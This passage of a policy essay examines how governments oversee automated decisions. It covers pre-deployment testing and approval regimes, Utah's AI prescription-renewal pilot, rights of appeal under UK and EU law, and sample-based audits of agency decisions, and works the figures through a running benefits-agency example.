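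The agency also needs these figures for each group. If 7,000 of the qualifying claimants are self-employed and the system wrongly refuses 1,400 of them, their error rate is 20%, compared with about 2% for everyone else. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen claims would include only about 70 of these people and could easily put their error rate anywhere from 11% to 29%. So the agency would have to deliberately include extra claims from small groups.

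Counting errors requires knowing the right answers. If the agency uses its caseworkers' past decisions as the answers, a system that copies their mistakes will get a perfect score. Experts need to re-examine the test claims without seeing what the system or the caseworkers decided.

The tests should use local cases and the task the system will perform. The company Doctronic applied to use AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. Its proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI would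 handle renewals.

A system should be compared with what people do now, not with an ideal official. Utah's regulators, for example, considered whether Doctronic's system should have to see a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of the record against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

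If a reviewer will be involved, the agency must test the system with the reviewer included. In the earlier examples, the same system led to 3,450 errors with careful caseworkers and 5,350 with overeager ones, and testing the software alone would have given 5,000 in both cases. (Good results in a test do not guarantee good results in use.)

### Who approves systems now

Several governments already require approval or assessment before use. None of the five regimes below lets the public vote on a particular system.

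| Regime | Who approves | What must be public | Can the public stop adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, automated administrative decisions | The agency itself | The agency's decision to adopt automation, and a notice in each automated decision | No, though parliament limits what agencies may automate |
| Canada, federal decisions | The department, or the Treasury Board where the impact is very high | The impact assessment, and at least a summary of any required peer review | No, though the Treasury Board consists of ministers |
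| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself | An entry in an EU database, with exceptions for fields such as policing | No |
| United States, diagnostic software | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A summary of the evidence and decision | No |
| Utah, AI pilots | The state's AI office and the regulator of the profession | The signed agreement | No, though people can comment and the state can end a pilot at any time |

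### Finland and Canada

Finland has a legal test for which decisions an authority may automate. According to slides on the bill by the legal researcher Hirvonen (2022), the decision must involve no discretion, or officials must have exercised the discretion in advance. After a flood, for example, officials could decide that relief grants do not count as income and write that into the system's rules. The system could then apply their decision to every claim.

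Finland's rules took effect on 1 May 2023, according to Traficom, the country's transport agency. Traficom uses no machine learning in its automated decisions and sends any case that needs individual assessment to an official. An authority must make a formal decision to adopt each automated procedure, and the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains that this decision gives the grounds for automating and the laws that apply. Under the act published by Finlex (2023), the official legal database, each automated decision must state that it was automated and where to find the adoption decision. A person who is refused must also be able to ask the authority for a correction free of charge.

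Organisations judge for themselves whether they meet the test. The pension insurer Varma, for instance, says in *Automated decision-making* that its automated decisions need no individual consideration "according to Varma's assessment".

The law also leaves a gap for decisions that software drafts and a person approves. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, sometimes uses software this way, with an officer checking and finalising the draft, and says this is not automated decision-making under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the officer approved every draft without reading it, the software would in effect be deciding, but the act's limits on automation would not obviously apply.

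Canada avoids this gap because its rules cover software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before it launches a system. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels, from level I, where the effects are usually brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are usually irreversible.

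The level determines most of the other requirements. From level II up, at least one outside expert must review the system, and the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explain that the findings must be public before launch. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve a level IV system. Levels III and IV also require a human to make the final decision, so Canada requires both advance approval and routine review for its most serious decisions.

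At level II, the benefits agency's system could refuse claims without human involvement or approval from senior officials, but at level III it would need both. The official responsible for the programme is also responsible for completing the assessment, and has an obvious reason to prefer the lower level.

### Product approval in Europe and America

The EU's AI Act relies on conformity assessment, in which a manufacturer shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including public benefits, providers do this themselves under Article 43. They check their own quality management, design process and technical documents, sign a declaration and register the system. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, and regulated products such as medical devices go through the procedures that already apply to them.

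A public agency that wants to use a high-risk system must also separately assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. It must identify who could be harmed, describe its plans for human oversight, and then notify the national authority, but it does not have to wait for approval. The Act also bans some uses, but Green complained that the 2021 proposal merely labelled as "high-risk" most of the uses that 62 civil society groups wanted banned.

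The FDA's approach to diagnostic software is stricter, because the regulator examines the evidence itself. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. To meet targets set in advance, the system had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it.

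The system detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The detection rate was only just above the target, and its margin of error ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could have been below the target. People who tested positive went on to see an eye specialist, but the system missed about one in eight people with the disease and told them to come back for another test in a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative, which for many people with diabetes was no eye examination.

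Later eye-screening systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS, had an easier route because their makers could show substantial equivalence to a product already on the market. A law passed at the end of 2022 also lets the FDA approve planned changes to a device in advance, so the maker does not have to return for each one.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah is trying something in between, using human review to collect the evidence for removing that review. The state's AI office can temporarily waive rules for a company if the professional regulator agrees. The statute, as set out in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation eligibility requirements*, sets a much lower standard than Green's, requiring that the technology offer potentially substantial benefits that "may outweigh" the risks.

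Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and launched in January 2026. Its AI can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start or change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

- A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- The AI sends the renewal, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
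- The AI renews prescriptions mostly on its own, and clinicians check a random sample.

Originally, Doctronic could leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 separately, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because a rarely used type of drug could otherwise have left that phase after a handful of cases. But 250 is still a small number for detecting rare harm. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

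Early results from Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills look encouraging. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Agreement rises to 97% if cases where a second doctor approved the renewal are included. The doctors also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated to them.

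These figures measure the doctors' agreement with the AI, though, not whether the renewals were right. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they could have missed it too. The doctors also work for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

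The trial also shows how little say outsiders can have. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live, and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the licensing board's role was advisory. It said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. However, the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the five-member board overseeing the programme consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

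The state's reply offered human review as reassurance, even though the trial is meant to remove most of that review. A doctor's name will stay on every prescription, including those no doctor has seen. The agreement protects doctors from professional discipline merely for being the named prescriber, and patients keep their right to sue. The doctor is therefore less likely to take the blame than Elish's operators were, but a patient who sees the name may still assume the doctor made the decision.

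Utah has since set up a working group with the medical board and says independent evaluators will examine new proposals. In October 2026, it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

### Cost, delay and who takes part

Validation takes a lot of work, but an agency does not have to repeat it for every claim. If experts re-examined 5,000 test claims at an hour each, the benefits agency would spend 5,000 hours, compared with 16,700 hours a year on routine review. The advantage disappears if the system changes often, because four full tests a year would take 20,000 hours.

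Small agencies would do worse. A town with 3,000 claims a year could review them all in 500 hours, so one test of this size would take as many hours as ten years of review. Small agencies could share a test, but it would then include cases from other places.

Requiring approval before use also delays good systems. If a year of testing holds back a system that would have made 3,000 fewer errors than the caseworkers, the public suffers those 3,000 errors. But suppose a bad system would make 4,000 more errors a year than the caseworkers and run for three years before anyone noticed. Testing would then prevent 12,000 errors each time it stopped a bad system, and would be worth the delay if more than one in five proposed systems were bad. Utah's approach reduces the harm from delay because patients can use the service while doctors check it.

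A harder problem is that the organisation promoting the system usually writes the case for it. Two of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study in its proposal, and the EU lets most providers assess themselves. Outside review helps, but in Canada the department chooses the reviewer, who may be a contractor. An approval based on weak evidence could give the same false assurance that Green finds in human review. Utah tries to limit this risk by stating that its agreements are not endorsements and by barring Doctronic from mentioning the agreement in advertising without permission. The best protection is probably an evaluator whom the promoter neither chooses nor pays, and who uses targets set before the results are known.

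Public approval depends on people taking part, and Green concedes that the problem of getting the public properly involved is still unsolved. Finland consulted widely on its automation rules, but the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*, which describes Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko's study of the responses, says that efforts to digitalise government appear to overlook ordinary citizens. Companies and professional bodies can pay someone to read a technical report, while most benefit claimants have neither the time to read one nor a reason to expect that the system will get their own claim wrong.

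Even a vote with high turnout may not protect the people most at risk. In the benefits example, the error rate is about 2% for 90% of qualifying claimants, who could reasonably vote for the system. The self-employed, whose error rate is 20%, would be outvoted. Publishing error rates by group would at least warn them, but they would also need a legal limit on how unequal those rates can be, which a majority could not vote to remove.

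## Appeal on request in place of routine review

A system can pass every test and still get some claims wrong. Under appeal on request, a person reviews a decision only if the claimant objects after it takes effect, so reviewers spend their time on decisions that someone has a reason to dispute.

In the running example, the benefits system refuses 30,600 of the 100,000 claims, 2,800 of them wrongly. Suppose half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 5% of those the system was right to refuse. The agency then has 2,790 appeals. At an hour each, these take about a sixth of the time that a ten-minute review of every claim would, and the 69,400 people whose claims succeed don't wait for a caseworker at all. (These appeal rates are invented, and a great deal depends on them.)

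### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

*The Right to Contest AI*, by the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021), works out what such an appeal could look like. It responds to American proposals that relied on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, and largely ignored calls for individual due process. The paper argues for a right to contest in addition to those measures, and would extend it to private decisions such as hiring, where the constitutional guarantee of due process generally does not apply.

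They see several obstacles to appeals. Some systems are hard to understand and therefore hard to challenge, and officials who trust a machine too much may be biased against anyone who disputes its results. Appeals also use up some of the money that automation saves.

Kaminski and Urban sort contestation laws into four types, using two distinctions. A law can prescribe the steps of a challenge in detail, or it can set a general standard and leave the steps to the organisation. It can also give people only a procedure, or back the procedure with a substantive right, meaning an entitlement to a particular result if the facts are as they say. An existing law illustrates each type:

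| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed rules** | The US system for removing material from websites after a copyright complaint | The US Fair Credit Billing Act, on disputed credit card charges |
| **General standard** | The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR | The EU "right to be forgotten", under which people can have some search results about them removed |

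The credit card law gives the customer 60 days to dispute a charge. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles. In the meantime it may not try to collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue. If the charge was an error, the company must remove it.

The copyright system is just as precise about procedure. A website removes the material, the person who posted it can object, and the website then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has gone to court. But the website never has to decide who is right. Article 22 grants a right to contest a decision but sets out no procedure for doing so.

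A procedural right to contest an automated decision helps a person much more if she also has a substantive right to the outcome. A benefits claimant usually does, because the law entitles her to the benefit if her income is below the limit, but a rejected job applicant usually has no right to the job. Unless the applicant can show discrimination or a mistake of fact, the employer can hear her appeal and lawfully reject her again.

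### What a working appeal needs

An appeal can fail at any point between the refusal and the correction. The benefits agency would have to provide all of the following:

- **Notice that a machine decided.** Without it, the claimant may assume that a caseworker has already considered her circumstances, and see no point in asking for one.
- **Reasons she can use.** "Your income is too high" gives her nothing to argue with. If the letter adds that her employer reported twice the monthly limit for March, she can see that the system has counted her overdue wages as ordinary pay.
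- **No fee.** People who have just been refused a benefit are among those least able to pay one.
- **A simple route.** If she has to find another office and write a legal argument, the agency will hear mostly from people with time, confidence or a lawyer.
- **The benefit kept while the appeal is pending.** Otherwise she may win after she has already lost her home.
- **A decider with power and time.** A caseworker who can't change the result, or has two minutes to consider it, will nearly always confirm it.
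- **A deadline.** Without one, the agency can defeat the appeal by leaving it unanswered.
- **Correction of all similar cases.** If the agency corrects only her claim, everyone who suffered the same error without appealing stays refused.

European courts have made the duty to give reasons stricter. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

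For many appeals, though, the data matter more than the logic. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whom a background check had flagged by mistake, needed to see that the criminal record was not hers, rather than learn how the software weighed such records. An accurate explanation of a system's logic may not help a claimant if it omits the false data the system used.

Keeping the benefit during an appeal is an old principle in American law. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments, because a recipient may have nothing to live on while she waits. The Court declined to require the same for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), partly because these do not depend on financial need.

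This protection helps only people who already receive a benefit, although the agency could make provisional payments to new applicants while they appeal. If all 2,790 appeals took four weeks and the agency paid everyone in the meantime, it would pay about 5,600 weeks of benefit to people who were entitled to it and almost as many to people who were not. Provisional payments would also encourage hopeless appeals, because anyone who appealed would get four weeks' money.

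Agencies are probably most likely to leave out the correction of similar cases. Suppose the fault with overdue wages causes 500 people to be wrongly refused, and 50 of them appeal and win. To help the other 450, the agency has to recognise that the 50 appeals had the same cause, search its records for that cause and reopen the claims. This is much harder if caseworkers reverse refusals without recording why. The Lawfare article *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save the government money in the long run. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* recommends recognising a group right to contest AI systems, which could spare the 450 from having to appeal individually.

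### The British reform

The United Kingdom moved its law towards review on request on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains that the new rules do not apply to decisions made before that date.

The old rules let an organisation fully automate a significant decision only under one of Article 22's three exceptions (contract, law or explicit consent). For most data, organisations may now do so on almost any of the usual legal grounds for processing personal data. The ICO describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026).

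Article 22C of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* version contains the four safeguards. The organisation must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- enable her to make representations about it;
- enable her to obtain human intervention;
- enable her to contest it.

The older, stricter approach still applies to "special category" data, which include information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision that uses such data only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives health insurance and the monitoring of staff absences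 as examples of where this might matter. A benefits agency could face the looser rules for a claim based on income and the stricter ones for a claim based on disability.

The act treats the police differently. They must normally offer the same four safeguards, but can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and that person's involvement must be meaningful. A suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't appeal against it, so Parliament required human review without a request in these cases. The same reasoning would support routine review wherever people are unlikely to find out that a machine has made a decision about them.

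The regulator has not yet finished its guidance on the safeguards. The ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the new regulator's report on online advertising, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the finished guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

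The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) is fairly demanding. An organisation must explain the particular decision instead of repeating its general privacy notice. A refused borrower, for instance, might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and what risk factors the system identified. When it announces the decision, the organisation should also explain how to challenge it.

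The draft also expects the reviewer to have suitable training, access to all the relevant data and the authority to change the result. She must consider any new evidence the affected person supplies. The organisation has one month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. Random spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person does not initiate them.

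That covers most of the list above. (Data protection law also generally makes such requests free.) But the draft doesn't require an agency to keep paying a benefit during an appeal, so a claimant with a complicated case could wait three months without it unless another law protects her. It tells organisations to monitor the results of reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system, but it doesn't require them to reopen the claims of people who never complained.

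### Objections to the British approach

The Public Law Project, a legal charity that works on government automation, opposed the change while the bill was before Parliament, mainly because of the burden it would place on individuals. The old law required an organisation to have a particular justification before it automated a significant decision, whereas the new one largely relies on the people affected to notice a bad decision and challenge it.

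There is some evidence that organisations don't do their part in this arrangement. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026) summarises the ICO's work with more than 30 employers on automated recruitment, which found that employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. Many also did not properly tell candidates about the automation or let them challenge the results. A rejected candidate who isn't told that the decision was automated won't know to use her right to contest it.

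She could complain to the regulator if she found out. But Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics threatened the ICO with legal action and accused it of ignoring thousands of complaints. They called its new way of sorting complaints a "digital bin". If they are right, organisations risk less by ignoring an appeal.

A less obvious weakness is the definition of an automated decision. The four safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and Article 22D lets a government minister specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, but could also declare that a brief look at the screen is enough. A claimant refused after such a look would then have neither a careful review nor the right to ask for one under this law.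 The act itself sets a low bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if a human merely had an opportunity to influence them.

Defenders of the reform can answer that the old prohibition protected people less than it seemed to. An organisation could avoid it by using a nominal reviewer, and the safeguards that applied under the contract and consent exceptions were much like the new ones. The government also considered the old rules too complex, although it estimated that the savings would be small. The case for the reform is strongest if organisations that used nominal reviewers now admit that they automate decisions and offer a proper appeal. But they have little incentive to do so, because a nominal reviewer still helps them avoid the safeguards unless someone proves that the reviewer's involvement was meaningless.

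### The attempt to loosen Article 22 in the EU

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's own Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package, which is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of situations in which organisations may make one. It would also make the contract exception easier to use, because an organisation could claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

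Under a strict reading of the current law, for example, a bank that already employs loan officers would struggle to show that it needs a machine to decide on loans. Under the proposal, the bank would no longer have to show this.

Member states removed the changes from their first compromise text in February 2026, a decision that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. But in April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second compromise text, announced that an amendment to Article 22 was back at the request of several governments. This version keeps the prohibition, its three exceptions and the wording about a right. It moves the looser reading of the contract exception into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them as an article does.

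The fourth text, in June, left the amendment and the recital unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). In the European Parliament, a joint draft report by two committees largely preserves the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can start once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree on a law, the current Article 22 stays in force.

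The recital could have a larger effect than its minor place in the text suggests. Decisions under the contract exception already carry a right to human intervention, so under a wider exception, more decisions about loans, insurance policies and online services would be automated, with a human stepping in only on appeal. A wider exception would change little for the benefits agency, which has no contract with its claimants and would still need a law authorising full automation.

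Another part of the package may affect appeals. Some governments want to let organisations refuse requests under the GDPR if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request is excessive or abusive. In its June note, the Council of the EU warned that this would affect people's ability to exercise their rights, but left the wording open for discussion. As Rijo points out, most people discover an automated decision by asking an organisation for their data. If organisations can refuse these requests more easily, fewer people will learn enough to appeal.

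### Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has already adopted something close to the critics' arrangement for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online services, a platform may let software remove a post or suspend an account without human review. But if the user complains, Article 20 requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform may not make solely by automated means.

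The article provides several parts of a working appeal. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, through a system that is easy to find and use. If the complaint is justified, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give reasons for its answer and tell the user that the dispute may be settled out of court. A separate article requires the platform to explain its original decision and say whether it used automation. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint rules.

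Routine review of a large platform's moderation decisions would be extremely expensive, because the platform makes far more of them than its staff could read. Waiting a few days for a holiday photo to reappear also does a user relatively little harm. The case for relying on appeals alone is weaker when the user is a journalist whose report matters only this week, and weaker still when the user loses her income.

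Article 20 sets no fixed deadline, and its "not solely" wording allows token human review, which has always been a problem with Article 22. A platform could show a moderator each complaint with the software's recommendation and give her ten seconds to agree.

### The reviewer on appeal

A moderator who hears appeals is a human in the loop, and so is a caseworker who hears benefits appeals. Critics who think the caseworker adds little when she reviews every claim have to explain why she would do better on appeal. She may do worse if she assumes that most people who appeal are just unhappy with the result.

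A reviewer can find mistakes more easily on appeal partly because she has new information. In routine review, she usually sees the same file as the system, so she has to look for a mistake without knowing where it might be or whether there is one. On appeal, a claimant can tell her, for example, that a payment in March was overdue wages and attach a letter from the employer. Checking that letter is much easier than searching 100,000 files for unusual payments, and it doesn't require her to understand how the system works.

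A caseworker who hears appeals also has fewer cases, and a larger share of them are wrong. In routine review, one in twenty of the system's decisions is wrong. With the appeal rates assumed earlier, 1,400 of the 2,790 appeals come from people whom the system wrongly refused. This makes her mistakes much less damaging. If she corrects half of the errors in routine review, she cancels the benefit by overturning about 2.6% of the correct decisions. On appeal, she would have to overturn about half of the correct refusals she sees to cancel it.

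These advantages disappear if the agency designs the appeal badly. A claimant who never learns why the system refused her can't supply the fact that it missed. If the form has no space for new evidence and the caseworker gets ten minutes, the appeal is just a routine review that happens later and only if the claimant requests it. An appeal can also give false assurance, much as a nominal reviewer can, because the agency can defend a poor system by pointing out that anyone may object.

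Even a good appeal process leaves some errors uncorrected. People don't appeal against payments they weren't entitled to, so the 2,200 wrongful payments in the example would remain, as would the wrongful refusals of the 1,400 people who did not appeal.

The agency could instead have caseworkers routinely review refusals and let the system approve claims on its own. At ten minutes each, 30,600 refusals would take 5,100 hours. If the caseworkers corrected half of the wrong refusals and overturned 1% of the right ones, as in the earlier example of careful review, there would be about 1,120 fewer errors. The 2,790 appeals would take a little over half that time in total. If the new evidence let caseworkers correct 80% of the wrong refusals among them, and they overturned 5% of the right ones, there would be 1,050 fewer errors.

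But if a quarter of the wrongly refused claimants appealed, instead of half, appeals would remove only 490 errors. Routine review of refusals would then prevent more than twice as many, because it covers people who never appeal.

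## Audits of agencies and of systems in use

An agency can also thoroughly examine a sample of its own decisions to find errors that nobody complains about, then work out what the wrong decisions have in common. In an institutional audit, outsiders examine the agency's systems, procedures and results as a whole.

Some faults, such as the system's high error rate for self-employed claimants, only show up when someone compares hundreds of files. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, notes that working out a computer system's logic is expensive, while the benefit is spread over the many decisions the system gets wrong. One claimant's appeal will rarely justify the expense. She argues that investigating the system's quality could replace some of the court-like procedures that automation has made ineffective.

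### Making accuracy the agency's job

This idea is older than the current debate about AI. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied American benefit programmes in the early 1970s and concluded that hearings and appeals could not make the programmes' decisions fair. He thought these procedures assumed a claimant who was "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful in developing and presenting facts", and few claimants were like that (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, *The New Due Process*, 2026). Mashaw wanted to make the agency responsible for finding errors. It would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, continually check its decisions against them, and provide training or extra staff where mistakes recurred.

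The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted much of this in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973). It also recommended measuring separately whether staff had gathered the right evidence (for example, by asking for a payslip) and whether they had decided correctly on that evidence (for example, by reading the payslip correctly).

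ACUS returned to the subject in 2021 with a recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, which warns agencies not to judge their quality from appeals alone, because the cases people appeal may not be typical. In the benefits example, half of the people who appeal were wrongly refused, compared with 9% of everyone the system refuses. Ho, Marcus and Ray, who wrote the report behind the recommendation, argue in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) that if agencies "err wholesale", appeals brought one at a time will leave many errors undetected.

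### Content moderation as a system

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, makes a similar argument about social media. Lawmakers tend to think of a platform as a court that rules on posts one by one, so they try to make it accountable by giving users more rights of appeal. Douek thinks that at the scale of a large platform this produces "accountability theatre". She wants the law to focus on the decisions a platform makes before any particular post comes up.

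One such decision is how certain the software must be before it removes a post. If a platform lowers that threshold from 90% to 70%, it may remove many more lawful posts. A user who complains under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act may get her own post back, but the threshold stays the same. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Ari Waldman writes that Douek's remedies include audits and separating the staff responsible for fair moderation from departments with conflicting aims. He warns that such measures can themselves become a performance.

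Kate Klonick, another scholar of online speech, objects in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that it isn't enough to call some things "systemic" and others not. The line is hard to draw here because appeals are part of the system too. A sudden rise in successful appeals may be the first sign that someone has set the threshold badly. Douek's argument is strongest against relying on appeals alone.

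### How many decisions to check

Suppose the benefits agency wants to know its system's error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, and expects the rate to be about 5%. The usual formula for the number of randomly chosen claims is

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the 0.01 is the margin of error. Examining these claims for an hour each would take 1,825 hours, about a ninth of the time the agency would spend on 100,000 ten-minute reviews. An agency with a million claims would need roughly the same sample. A town with 3,000 claims would still need more than 1,100, so sampling saves small agencies much less.

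The sample also measures the error rate better than the hurried reviews do. In the earlier example of careful review, caseworkers corrected 2,500 wrong results and overturned 950 right ones. An agency that counted all 3,450 overrides as errors would estimate the system's error rate at about 3.5% instead of 5%.

The margin of error accounts only for chance, though. If the experts who re-examine the claims are wrong 2% of the time, they will disagree with the system on about 6.8% of claims, and a larger sample won't fix that. Having two experts examine each claim independently would help.

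The auditors would need extra cases from small groups, as with tests before use. A group that makes up 1% of claimants contributes only about 18 cases to the random sample. If the auditors find three errors among them, the group's true error rate could plausibly be from 4% to 41%. They would need about 250 cases from that group to measure a rate of around 20% to within five percentage points.

ACUS calls this stratified sampling and notes that it may miss problems outside the chosen categories. It suggests combining methods. A random sample can reveal unexpected problems, extra samples can measure known risks, and a targeted search can follow up a suspicion. Software can help with searches. The US Social Security Administration has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error, according to The Regulatory Review article.

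Auditors should sample refusals as well as awards. Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, warned that checking only awards would push officials towards refusing people. He thought an agency should do so only if evidence showed that awards were wrong more often than refusals. He also thought that refusing a severely disabled person does more harm than a mistake about someone on the borderline, so an agency could halve its error rate by fixing borderline cases and still leave the worst errors in place.

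### What the auditors examine

Auditors can see from an error rate that something is wrong, but they also need to find out why and who could have prevented it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes how the UK's data protection regulator audits an organisation's procedures, processes, records and activities, as well as its software.

Take the fault from the appeals example, in which the system counts overdue wages as ordinary pay and wrongly refuses 500 people a year. About nine of them would turn up in a random sample of 1,825 claims. The auditors could then follow the problem through the agency's records:

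- Error rates by group might reveal that most of the nine work in trades where employers often pay late.
- Complaints and overturned decisions might include 50 successful appeals on the same ground that nobody had connected.
- Override records might show that caseworkers had been correcting the mistake by hand, and whether anyone had told a manager.
- The log of changes to the system might date the fault to a software update in March.
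- The contract would show whether the vendor had to test its updates and give auditors the data.
- Approval records would identify the official who accepted the update, and what test results that person had seen.

Many agencies will not have all of these records unless the law requires them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule that the system applies, for example by changing what counts as income, the agency would have to go through a new legal process before using the update. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that agencies secure the necessary documents and data when they buy a system.

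Responsibility is harder to trace when several organisations contribute to a decision. *Data Patching* (2026) notes that audits are easier when there is one bounded system to examine and someone who can answer for it. The record of the overdue wages might have passed from an employer to the tax office and then to the benefits agency, and each could blame the others. An audit of the benefits agency alone might find the wrong refusals without finding where the mistake began.

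### Choosing an auditor

The people who know an agency best are usually the least independent of it:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own auditors | Usually the best, including staff and draft decisions | Weakest, because they work for the agency | Only if managers agree |
| National audit office | Broad legal access to public records, sometimes less to a vendor's | Strong | Usually none, but it can report to parliament |
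| Regulator | Can demand records within its field | Usually strong, though government may control its budget | Often, by legal order |
| Outside researchers | Whatever they can obtain | Strong, unless they depend on the agency for data or money | None, except through publicity or the courts |

The law can make internal auditors more independent. Title 38 of the US Code requires the quality assurance body for veterans' benefits to meet general government standards of independence. But outsiders may still distrust internal audits, particularly because agencies and companies rarely publish them, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out.

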